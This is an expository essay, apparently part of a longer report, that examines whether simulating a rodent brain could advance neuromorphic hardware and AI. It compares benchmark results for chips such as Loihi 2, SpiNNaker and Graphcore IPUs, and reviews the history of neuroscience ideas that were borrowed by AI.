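Even perfect data might not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and games consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. They simulated the chip from a complete wiring map while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor without error and repeat any experiment exactly.

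They then analysed the chip with common methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time and found some that were essential for only one game. Each of these was part of a basic operation, such as addition, that the other games did not need in the same way, so a neuroscientist who concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken. The activity of other transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no special role in producing it. Statistical analysis of the whole chip's activity detected real signals, including its clock, but did not reveal how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

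Critics replied that a chip is a poor substitute for a brain. A processor uses the same circuits for every program and keeps the program in separate memory, so removing a transistor reveals little about any one game. Brains have more specialised parts, and much of their program is in the connections, so removing a brain region can be more informative. The loss of smell-guided behaviour without the mushroom body suggests this. Neuroscientists also design their experiments around hypotheses and wouldn't choose three complex games as their only tests. These objections to the comparison are fair, but they leave open how anyone would find the right hypothesis in a large set of recordings.

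Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should first study behaviour carefully enough to work out what problem the brain is solving, and only then look for the circuit that solves it. By this argument, a more complete map or simulation can't make up for not knowing what that problem is.

The fly's internal compass supports them. It is a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. Minnick and colleagues cite a model built from the known cell types in this circuit, which reproduced the compass over a wide range of parameters. But theorists had proposed such rings in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of their direction, long before anyone had mapped the fly's brain, so researchers could use the map to test an existing idea. They have no hypothesis nearly as precise for most of the mouse cortex.

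## Measurements of neuromorphic hardware and its bottlenecks

Engineers have already built neuromorphic computers without a simulated brain to work from. The largest can hold more than a billion simple neurons, many times the number in a mouse brain. Researchers have run the same test on several machines to compare their speed and energy use. The results show what limits the hardware, and a simulated rodent brain might help to overcome some of these limits.

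### How a spike crosses a digital chip

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 128 small processors called neurocores. Each has 192 kilobytes of its own memory, where it stores the state of its neurons and their input synapses. The neurocores have no shared main memory.

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, describe how they ran Shiu's model of the fly brain on 12 of these chips. A spike travels through the system in five steps:

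1. At every time step, the source core runs a short program for each of its neurons, which adds new input, applies the leak and checks the voltage against the threshold.
2. When a neuron fires, the core sends out messages, each containing three numbers: the target chip, the target core and an index.
3. Routers pass each message from core to core until it reaches its target.
4. The target core looks up the index in its own memory and finds a list of synapses. Each entry gives a strength, a delay and the number of a receiving neuron.
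5. The core adds the strength to that neuron's input buffer, in the slot for the time step when the spike is due.

The Chinese chip Darwin3 has a similar layout. *Darwin3* (2023) describes a grid of 576 tiles, each with its own router and all but one with a neuron core.

This design saves energy in two ways. First, in step 4, the core reads the synapses from memory right beside its circuits. A conventional processor often has to fetch them from a separate memory chip, which typically takes around a hundred times as much energy, and far more than the addition itself. Second, a neuron that doesn't fire sends no messages, so the chip doesn't read any of its output synapses, just as in an event-driven simulator. The chip still has to update the neuron at every step.

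Wang and colleagues measured how the chips' speed depends on firing rate by making all the simulated neurons fire at a chosen average rate. At 0.5 spikes a second, the chips simulated one second of activity in 0.19 seconds, 54 times faster than the simulator Brian 2 on conventional hardware. At 40 spikes a second, they took 5.8 seconds and were only 2.4 times faster. Most mammalian neurons fire rarely, so a mouse brain should suit such chips. But Wang and colleagues did not compare the chips with graphics processors (GPUs), which are the stronger competitor.

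### Analog circuits and memristors

Loihi 2 calculates a neuron's voltage digitally, whereas an analog chip has a circuit whose voltage behaves like the neuron's. Charge leaks from a capacitor through a resistor as the leaky integrate-and-fire equation describes, so the analog chip does not need to calculate the leak.

The best-known example is BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg University. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) describes a version that fills a silicon wafer with 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. Its circuits react much faster than biological neurons, so it simulates a second of activity in a tenth of a millisecond. Spikes still travel between the circuits as digital signals.

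Memristors could make synapses analog too. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a synaptic strength without needing power to maintain it. Engineers arrange memristors in a grid, with one at every crossing of an input wire and an output wire. If *V*<sub>i</sub> is the voltage on input wire *i*, and *G*<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance (the inverse of resistance) of the memristor joining it to output wire *j*, the current on the output wire is

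$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i.$$

The grid performs every multiplication and addition at once, in the place where it stores the strengths.

The disadvantage of analog components is that no two are identical. Suppose each memristor's conductance is off by a random 10 percent. If a neuron receives 1,000 equal inputs, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about 0.3 percent. But cortical neurons receive excitation and inhibition that nearly balance. With 1,000 excitatory inputs and 950 inhibitory ones, the net input is 50 and the typical error is 4.4, or about 9 percent of the net. Memristors can also drift over time, and if many drift in the same direction, their errors don't cancel.

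Investors are interested in analog computing despite these problems. 최 (2026) reports in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다…AI 컴퓨팅의 근본을 재설계하는 ‘언컨벤셔널 AI’* that Unconventional AI, a San Francisco start-up that plans to compute with the physics of silicon circuits, raised $475 million about two months after its founding. The company aims to cut the energy AI uses a thousandfold, but it has not yet shown measurements to support this.

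### The cortical microcircuit test

The nearest thing to a standard test is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, published by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann in 2014. It has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. A mouse brain has about a thousand times as many neurons, but each neuron in the model has a realistic number of connections, about 3,900.

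Each machine has to simulate the model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and reproduce the reference firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons. Researchers then compare the real-time factor and the energy per synaptic event. If a machine draws a steady power *P* and has a real-time factor *q*, the energy is

$$E_{\text{syn}} = \frac{P\,q}{N K \nu},$$

where *N* is the number of neurons, *K* the number of output synapses per neuron and *ν* the average firing rate, about 3.2 spikes a second. The denominator comes to about 960 million synaptic events for each simulated second.

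The table includes FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Energy is in nanojoules (billionths of a joule).

| Hardware | Type | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 server nodes, 2018 | CPU | 2.5 | 9,900 |
| 2 server nodes, 2022 | CPU | 0.53 | 480 |
| Nvidia V100, 2018 | GPU | 1.8 | 470 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 2023 | GPU | 0.27 | 74 |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | Neuromorphic | 20 | 4,400 |
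| SpiNNaker, 2019 | Neuromorphic | 1 | 600 |
| neuroAIx, 35 boards, 2023 | FPGA | 0.05 | 48 |
| One Agilex 7, 2024 | FPGA | 0.79 | 9 to 21 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs, 2026 | AI accelerator | 0.044 | 13 |

The speed record dates from October 2026. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time on four IPUs. Graphcore designed these chips for ordinary AI models, so they are not neuromorphic and have no special circuits for spikes. But like neuromorphic chips, they put memory beside computation, with 624 kilobytes for each of an IPU's 1,472 cores. For this test at least, local memory seems to matter more than circuits built for spikes.

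SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, has a better design than its result in the table suggests. It simulates neurons in software, on chips with up to 18 low-power ARM processors similar to those in early mobile phones. The chips have 130-nanometre features, compared with 12 for the V100, yet in 2019 SpiNNaker was faster than the V100 had been a year earlier. Senk and colleagues found that for CPUs and GPUs, the real-time factor is roughly proportional to the square of the feature size. If SpiNNaker and the FPGA systems follow the same rule, versions with modern features could run about a hundred times faster than real time, though this is an extrapolation and the new chips would need funding.

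The energy figures are less comparable than the speeds. The SpiNNaker figure covers all power drawn from the wall, including by fans and switches, while the IPU figure covers only the processors. The Agilex 7 figure is lower, but it leaves out even more. A reduced version of the model on BrainScaleS used at most 12 nanojoules per event, but the wafer has only 43 million synapses, too few for the full model.

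All these machines are far less efficient than a brain. Senk and colleagues cite estimates that a synaptic event in a brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules (millionths of a nanojoule), so the IPUs use 17,000 to 690,000 times as much.

A machine can also pass the test without storing individual synaptic strengths, which is a weakness for anyone hoping to run a connectome. Giving every synapse in a population the same average strength leaves the measured correlations unchanged, and one of the FPGA systems even regenerated its connections from random seeds. The model performs no task, so the test can't show whether a synaptic event that uses less energy is as useful as one that uses more.

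### The largest machines compared with a mouse

Manufacturers usually advertise neuromorphic computers by neuron count. Two of these computers have many more neurons than a mouse brain but far fewer synapses per neuron.

| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain | 70 million | 100–300 billion | 1,400–4,300 | 0.02 watts |
| SpiNNaker, a million processors (estimate) | 7 million | 29 billion | 3,900 | 56 kilowatts |
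| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | up to 2.6 kilowatts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | 2 kilowatts |

The figures in the SpiNNaker row are scaled up from the microcircuit test, which used 12 boards with 10,368 processors. The largest SpiNNaker machine has just over a million processors. Users could fit more neurons on it by accepting slower simulation or coarser time steps. Its successor, SpiNNaker2, has 22-nanometre features, and its developers expect about ten times the density and energy efficiency of the original. If they are right, a SpiNNaker2 machine as large as the original could hold roughly as many neurons and synapses as a mouse brain.

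Intel (2024) delivered Hala Point, a computer the size of a microwave oven with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Intel compares the machine's neuron count to that of an owl's brain but says it is not intended for neuroscience modelling. Intel's main efficiency figure, 15 trillion operations a second per watt, comes from an ordinary neural network. Engineers had removed nine-tenths of the network's connections and used random noise as input, and only about 10 percent of its neurons were active. These conditions favour a chip that saves energy by skipping work.

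Hala Point's memory can't store separate data for each of its advertised 128 billion synapses. Its 140,544 neurocores have 192 kilobytes each, for a total of 27.6 gigabytes, or 1.7 bits per synapse. The advertised total is therefore possible only if many connections share stored data. A connectome offers much less opportunity for such sharing. At two bytes per synapse, which is barely enough for a strength and a short address, the memory would hold about 14 billion synapses, at most a seventh of those in a mouse brain.

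In practice, the fly simulation put an average of 11,500 neurons and 1.25 million connections on each chip. That is about 1 percent of the advertised million neurons. At that density, Hala Point would hold 13 million neurons, as many as a mouse's cortex and hippocampus combined, but only 1.4 billion connections. Better software could fit more connections, since the fly model used only 56 percent of the memory in the cores it occupied.

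Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey from 960 Darwin3 chips and says the machine's neuron count approaches that of a macaque. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it has over 100 billion synapses. The university has used it to run a "brain-inspired" version of the DeepSeek language model and to simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales".

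In a related project, *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) put 64 Darwin3 chips on one wafer and mapped a mouse brain onto half of them. Those 32 chips have room for 75 million neurons, enough for a mouse, but only 3.2 billion synapses, about 3 percent of a low estimate for a mouse brain. The team reports a correlation of 0.645 for the accuracy of the mouse model's connectivity, compared with 0.896 for a zebrafish model.

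Zhu and colleagues also report an energy of 4.9 picojoules (thousandths of a nanojoule) per synaptic operation, about 2,700 times less than the IPUs used in the microcircuit test. But a chip running a realistic brain model is idle most of the time, between spikes. If each of the wafer's 6.4 billion synapses received one spike a second and the wafer still drew its typical 100 watts, each event would use 16 nanojoules, slightly more than on the IPUs. The wafer would probably draw less power at such low activity, which would put its actual energy per event between the two figures. Measuring the wafer's power while it runs the microcircuit would settle the question.

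### Memory and connections

The main trade-off in this kind of hardware is that putting memory on the chip makes it fast but limits how much there is. Hala Point, for example, can read 16 petabytes of memory a second, according to Intel. That is as fast as the clock-driven mouse simulation calculated earlier requires, and matching it would take about 5,300 H100s. But the simulation occupies 1.6 terabytes, 58 times as much memory as Hala Point has.

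The IPUs have the same problem. The microcircuit barely fits on four of them, so at that density 100 billion synapses would take about 1,300 IPUs. By contrast, 20 H100s have enough memory for a mouse brain, even with 16 bytes per synapse instead of the 7 that Schöfmann and colleagues use.

A study of the roundworm suggests that connections will limit larger models more than neurons do. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) simulated all 302 of the worm's neurons on one Loihi 2 chip. They compared this network with one containing only the 18 neurons that responded to stimulation of two touch sensors. The full network had 17 times as many neurons but needed 121 times as much memory. Rosen and colleagues conclude that storing and routing connections may limit the size of such simulations.

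The conclusion is sensible, but the figure of 121 partly reflects the software used, which represents the connections as a table with an entry for every possible pair of neurons. Going from 18 neurons to 302 increases the number of entries 281-fold, from 324 to 91,204, while the number of actual synapses rises only 25-fold, to 3,119. A program that stored only the actual synapses would probably need far less memory.

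The same study reports that Loihi 2 was 1,211 times faster than the standard simulator NEURON running on a small Nvidia computer, and used about 2,200 times less energy. Loihi 2 drew about half as much power, so nearly all of the energy saving came from finishing sooner. The baseline was weak. Simulating 302 simple neurons takes very little arithmetic, but the Nvidia computer took about 100 seconds for each simulated second, so it must have spent most of that time on overhead. Accuracy was mixed. The spike times of the two stimulated neurons, the only ones that fired, roughly matched the reference, but the voltages across the full network had a correlation of just 0.43 with it.

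The fly connectome provides better evidence that connections are the bottleneck. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of inputs, but a few have thousands, and one has 10,356. Wang and colleagues found that some of these neurons would not fit on any core. They first limited each neuron to 4,096 inputs, which changed the connectome and still required 20 chips.

Many synapses have the same strength, so the second solution lets them share entries. If 500 neurons each connect to a target with a strength of 1, the target's core can store one entry for all 500. This cut the longest list from 10,356 entries to 165, and the complete connectome fitted on 12 chips. This method requires more messages, because a neuron can no longer reach several targets on the same core with one message. It also depends on fixed strengths, because a synapse needs its own entry once learning changes its strength.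 Regenerating synapses from a seed on a supercomputer also depends on fixed strengths.

### Getting spikes to the right place on time

Links between chips are much slower than links within them. Hala Point can move 3.5 petabytes a second between cores but only 5 terabytes a second between chips, 700 times less. Zhu and colleagues built their wafer to avoid the circuit boards that usually connect neuromorphic chips. They say these boards worsen bandwidth, delay and energy efficiency by several orders of magnitude, and that slow links can disrupt spike-timing-dependent plasticity by delaying spikes.

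In the microcircuit test, adding hardware can slow the simulation down. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs from four to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 times faster than real time to at most 15.6. Each processor already had so little work that the longer communication paths added more time than the extra processors saved.

Uneven work across threads causes further delay. The team estimates that an IPU thread (one of six tasks that a core runs in turn) handles an average of 2.7 active synapses per time step, but that the busiest of the 35,328 threads handles about 18. All the others have to wait for it before the next step can begin.

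These delays matter because researchers want to run simulations at a hundred times real time, mainly to study learning. Each 0.1-millisecond step would then have to finish in one microsecond. According to Senk and colleagues, a message on a modern supercomputer network takes about half a microsecond. On a GPU, starting a new operation takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one leading simulator starts four per step. This limits the simulator to about ten times real time, however fast the GPU calculates.

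### Training, precision and software

Spiking networks are hard to train with backpropagation, which uses derivatives to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error. A spiking neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a small change usually has no effect and the derivative is zero. Researchers either replace this step with a smooth curve during training, or train an ordinary network and convert it to spikes. They usually train on GPUs and use the neuromorphic chip only to run the finished network.

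Loihi 2 can also adjust synapses while it runs, using spike-timing-dependent plasticity and a version that responds to rewards. These rules suit the hardware because they use little beyond the information already at the synapse. But networks trained only with simple local rules perform much worse on difficult tasks than networks trained with backpropagation.

Precision is a concern even for digital chips. To store each connection strength in 9 bits, Wang and colleagues had to cap 1,091 of the fly's strongest connections, or 0.007 percent of the total. Capping them raised the firing rates of a noticeable group of neurons. Since a few strong connections can have this effect, an analog chip might need to make some synapses more accurate than others.

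Poor software can make a chip seem less capable than it is. Within a year, SpiNNaker went from running the microcircuit test 20 times slower than real time to running it in real time, on the same kind of chip. The team doubled the number of boards, but the main change was how it divided the work between processors. Neuromorphic chips also differ so much that programs often have to be rewritten for each one. Rosen and colleagues consider this a major reason why neuroscientists seldom use the chips.

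Reading out results can also be awkward. In the fly simulation, each Loihi 2 chip had about 11,500 neurons but only 992 counters for recording spikes, and using the counters slowed the simulation considerably. Researchers who want to observe everything in a simulated brain may find an ordinary computer more convenient.

### Competition from chips without spikes

A new neuromorphic chip has to outperform the GPUs on sale when it is finished, which may be much better than those on sale when its design began. Between 2018 and 2023, the best GPU simulation of the microcircuit became nearly seven times faster and came to use about a sixth of the energy. Sales of GPUs for other purposes paid for most of that progress.

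GPUs running ordinary AI also reduce the energy needed per request to move data, by processing many users' requests together. If a GPU fetches a weight from memory once for a hundred requests, each request accounts for a hundredth of the energy of that fetch. Neuromorphic chips have a clearer advantage when data arrives in a single stream and needs an immediate response, as with video from a robot's camera.

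IBM's TrueNorth chip, which came out of the SyNAPSE programme, had a million spiking neurons, but each could receive only 256 inputs. Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM then designed NorthPole, which it presented in 2023. Like TrueNorth, NorthPole has memory spread among its cores, but it runs ordinary neural networks instead of spiking ones. In 2024, IBM used 16 NorthPole cards to run a language model with 3 billion parameters, which produced each token (a word or part of a word) in less than a millisecond.

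Sixteen cards were enough because the model was small. Each card's chip has 224 megabytes of memory, so the 16 cards together hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and the model's 3 billion 4-bit parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need more than 2,000 cards.

Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI processors, has taken local memory further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its machines run a fast version of ChatGPT, also without spikes. Circuits and memory already cover the entire wafer, so Cerebras plans to stack more memory on top in a later generation. Putting memory beside computation is therefore already a commercial success in AI, and it did not require simulating a brain.

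It is still unsettled whether spiking hardware is better than conventional processors. *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years developing a new kind of processor, possibly a neuromorphic one. That timescale suggests Intel does not expect Loihi 2 to replace GPUs soon.

### Where a rodent simulation could help

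Many of the bottlenecks are ordinary engineering problems. A simulated mouse brain would not show anyone how to stack memory on a wafer, make memristors more uniform or write a better compiler, and it would not slow the improvement of GPUs.

Routing is different because engineers need to know what traffic to expect. The microcircuit's connections are random within each pair of cell populations, so a chip can't save much by placing connected neurons together. Real cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so a chip might need far fewer long-distance links. To find out, engineers need a wiring map and realistic firing rates, but not a simulation that behaves like a mouse. The fly connectome has already shown that a chip must accommodate a few neurons with thousands of inputs. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex could provide similar guidance, though only for local connections.

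A simulation could also show how accurate the hardware has to be. An engineer could add random errors to the synapses, or store them in fewer bits, until the simulated animal began to perform worse. If it still performed well despite large errors, cheap analog components would become much more attractive. But this experiment needs a model that can perform a task. The microcircuit's tests are too easy for this purpose, since it passes them even when all the synapses in a population are equally strong.

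The greatest benefit would come from discovering how brains learn. A local rule that could train large networks as well as backpropagation does would let neuromorphic chips learn without constantly sending detailed error signals back through the network. Researchers can't find such a rule in a model with frozen weights, however many neurons it has. They could start with a model much smaller than a rodent brain. At the record speed, four IPUs simulate a day of the microcircuit's activity in about an hour. The current version has fixed synapses, but Schöfmann and colleagues consider the IPU promising for studying networks whose synapses change.

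## The record of ideas passing from neuroscience to AI

Even if a simulated rodent brain revealed how brains learn, engineers would still have to turn that knowledge into better AI. They have borrowed from neuroscience before, but mostly simple ideas from decades ago. None of the best-known examples came from simulating a brain or mapping its wiring.

### Artificial neurons

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a unit that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and showed that networks of such units could compute logical functions. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added adjustable weights and a rule for learning from mistakes. The units in today's AI models still multiply their inputs by weights, add the results and apply a simple function to the total. This history supports the claim in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran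 and colleagues, 2017) that deep learning came directly from neuroscience.

The McCulloch–Pitts framework was crude as biology, and the historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it is "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems. Engineers would probably have invented the single artificial neuron without the biology, since statisticians were already using weighted sums to classify things in the 1930s. It is less clear when they would have tried connecting thousands of these units in layers. In the decades after McCulloch and Pitts, most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, and the example of the brain gave a minority a reason to persist with networks.

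Backpropagation, the method that made layered networks trainable, is an application of calculus. Hassabis and colleagues point out that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first recognized its significance for intelligence in the 1980s. These researchers contributed to AI, but they did not base the method on any discovery about the brain.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, are the clearest example of AI borrowing from neuroscience. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in a small region of the retina. They later described cells that seemed to pool the output of several simpler ones. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers modeled on these two cell types in 1980, and Yann LeCun's team trained a practical version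 with backpropagation in 1989.

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024), the Harvard neuroscientist Samuel Gershman objects that convolutional networks contradicted the data from the start. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so every unit detects the same pattern in a different place. But Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied in shape and symmetry, and responded to regions 4 to 10 degrees across.

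Sharing weights across the image was biologically unrealistic, but it also made the networks practical. A 5-by-5 filter can take 9,216 positions in an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Sharing one filter takes 25 weights, while a separate filter for each position would take 230,400. Engineers had good reason to share weights whatever the cortex does, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. They already used sliding filters in signal processing, so they would probably have found convolutional networks eventually, even without neuroscience. The arrangement of filtering and pooling in successive layers owes more to Hubel and Wiesel.

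### Learning from reward

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, is a way to learn which situations lead to reward without waiting for the reward to arrive. The program keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the future reward to expect from each situation *s*. When it moves to a new situation *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it updates the old estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

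Here *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose an animal has learned that a bell means food, so the bell has a value of 1. A light then comes on before the bell, and no food follows. If *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 1, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.1, although food has never followed the light. Animals also learn this way, which psychologists call second-order conditioning.

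Hassabis and colleagues say the development of temporal-difference learning was "inextricably intertwined" with research on animal behaviour. Gershman agrees that there was a connection but thinks it was weak. Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto published a model of conditioning in 1981 and another in 1990, based on largely the same experiments, but only the later model used temporal-difference learning. Gershman argues that if the experiments had suggested the algorithm, the two researchers should have found it by 1981. They worked out the engineering problem in the years between the two models.

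Studies of dopamine came too late to contribute. The well-known evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward dates from 1997, nine years after the temporal-difference learning algorithm. Engineers would very likely have found the algorithm without research on animals, because Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 already adjusted its evaluation of a position using its evaluation of later ones.

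### Experience replay

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. It stored past experiences and trained on them repeatedly in random order, a technique called experience replay. Without replay, a network trains on consecutive, similar moments and tends to overwrite what it learned before.

Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind say that theories of memory directly inspired experience replay. They cite a 1995 theory in which the hippocampus stores events quickly and replays them during rest, so that the cortex can learn from them gradually. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay in 1992, so the theory cannot have been the original source, though it may well have encouraged DeepMind to use the technique. The 1995 theory was also partly an answer to a problem that researchers had noticed in artificial networks.

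### Attention and transformers

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of modern language models. Its main operation is called attention. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Token *i* then collects information from the others:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

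The weight *w*<sub>ij</sub> is large when the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*. The length of the query is *d*. In the sentence "The dog slept because it was tired", the token "it" can give a large weight to "dog" and take in information about the dog.

Visual attention in primates moves from one place to the next, and some AI systems have copied this. Hassabis and colleagues describe networks from 2010 and 2014 that processed an image as a series of glimpses and selected the next location each time. They also credit research on attention to memories with inspiring a 2014 translation system that referred back to selected words in the original sentence. But its developers had a practical reason for the design, since earlier systems had to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers.

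Transformers resemble the brain less than earlier networks did. They compare all the tokens at once, which suits graphics processors, and they lack the recurrent loops found throughout the brain. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes them as notably un-brain-like, with no internal dynamics or ability to tell time. Ideas may now be passing from AI to neuroscience. In *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), the physicist Claudius Gros proposes that neuroscientists look in the brain for principles that have worked in AI, including attention.

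### What the record supports

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) give the most ambitious reading of this history in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, where they call neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. They want more funding for research that combines the fields, and they propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave just like a real one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

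Zador and colleagues also acknowledge that AI borrows from neuroscience far less than it used to, and often draws on findings that are decades old. They blame a shortage of researchers trained in both fields, which might explain why it took decades to get from Hubel and Wiesel's work to modern convolutional networks. Another explanation is that engineers have already used the easy ideas. The history of the transformer fits this second explanation better, because its inventors did not need a neglected discovery about the brain.

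Gershman raises the more basic objection that researchers cannot read a principle directly off biological data, because they must already know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists took information theory and statistical decision theory from other fields before they could find anything similar in neurons. He suggests looking for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, as happened with the dopamine discovery, the algorithm is probably worth pursuing. Hassabis and colleagues make nearly the same point when they list validating existing AI methods as one of neuroscience's two main benefits for AI.

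Gershman and Hassabis's group hardly differ on the point that matters for brain simulation. Hassabis and colleagues want to know which algorithms the brain uses and consider the exact biological mechanism less relevant. They explicitly contrast their approach with the Blue Brain Project and neuromorphic computing. In *Inspired, but not mimicking*, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly says that neuroscience can suggest what to try, but that engineers usually need mathematics to work out how. So even if neuroscience deserves all the credit its supporters give it, the record supports experiments and theories about particular abilities more than detailed copies of tissue.

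One newer example comes closer to what a simulation might provide. Microscope studies of living mice found that some synapses grow when an animal learns a task and then resist change for months. Hassabis and colleagues describe an algorithm based partly on this finding, elastic weight consolidation (2017). After a network learns one task, the algorithm penalizes changes to each weight, most strongly for the weights that mattered most to that task. The network can then learn another task with less damage to the first. Data on individual synapses therefore helped produce a learning algorithm, but the data came from watching synapses change, which neither a connectome nor a frozen-weight model can show.

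### AI systems with a fly's wiring

Researchers have also tried using connectomes directly as designs for artificial networks. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) describes a network built from the complete connectome of a fly larva. Earlier studies had used only parts of the adult fly's connectome. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, report the clearest success. They built a network of about 166,700 units and 25.6 million connections with the wiring of the male fruit fly. They ignored the biological connection strengths and trained all the strengths from scratch.

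For comparison, they trained rewired networks in which every unit kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. One task was to add two numbers that summed to at most 100. In the other, the network received signals from imaginary touches on a fly's legs and had to match two sequences of them with the right descriptions. The fly wiring did better on both tasks.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a network wired like a fly's connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They first trained this network to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already make the body walk and fly, then improved it by trial and error. But Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found no benefit from real wiring in a model of the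 fly's visual system.

| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (Cho and colleagues), correct answers | 92.8% | 67.9% |
| Matching descriptions (Cho and colleagues), correct | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Walking with a sharp turn (Jin and colleagues), error in direction | 8.3° | 13.6° |
| Detecting motion (Dhiman), error score after five training steps | 0.516 | 0.517 |

Dhiman's study shows how easily a false advantage can appear. At first, the connectome had an error score of 0.514 and a random network 0.698, but both had started from settings already trained on the connectome. When both started from the same untrained settings, the gap disappeared. The study is still weak evidence that wiring never matters, because it stopped after ten training steps at most and rewired no more than about a third of the connections. Cho and colleagues left less than 1 percent of the original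 connections in their rewired networks.

The result for addition is less consistent than the averages suggest, because one of the four runs with fly wiring scored only 79 percent. The language result is firmer. In a larger comparison, the fly wiring scored 71 percent, and the best of 20 rewired networks scored 59 percent. An ordinary recurrent network with about as many weights scored 9 percent, less than random guessing would be expected to score. But AI companies use transformers for language rather than ordinary recurrent networks, and these tasks are trivial for transformers. Cho and colleagues have shown that fly wiring is better than similar random wiring, but they have not shown that it is better than current AI.

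They also don't know which feature of the wiring helps. In the fly, 30 percent of connections have a partner running the other way, compared with 0.5 percent in the rewired networks. Researchers could test whether two-way connections explain the advantage by using rewired networks that keep them. If they do explain it, engineers could add two-way connections to any network without using a connectome, and the rule would be a principle extracted from a brain.

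Evolved wiring can also hurt performance. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) summarises an experiment on the fly's compass circuit. After training, the real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions, too few to establish an advantage. When the network had to update its heading as the fly turned, all 30 rewired versions did better than the real one, even though the circuit does this in a living fly. This result came from one way of feeding in the turning signal, and the fly may use another.

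Work with rodent data has barely begun. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes recurrent networks whose starting weights come from the MICrONS map and recordings of mouse visual cortex. Like the fly studies, this work needed a wiring map but not a working simulation of the animal.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Neuroscientists had very little data when the main transfers to AI took place. Hubel and Wiesel recorded one cell at a time, and nobody could watch thousands of synapses change. AI may therefore have borrowed few ideas because so little was known about the brain, rather than because few of the brain's mechanisms are useful to AI. A rodent simulation that could learn would give engineers, for the first time, a working example whose learning rules they could alter one at a time.

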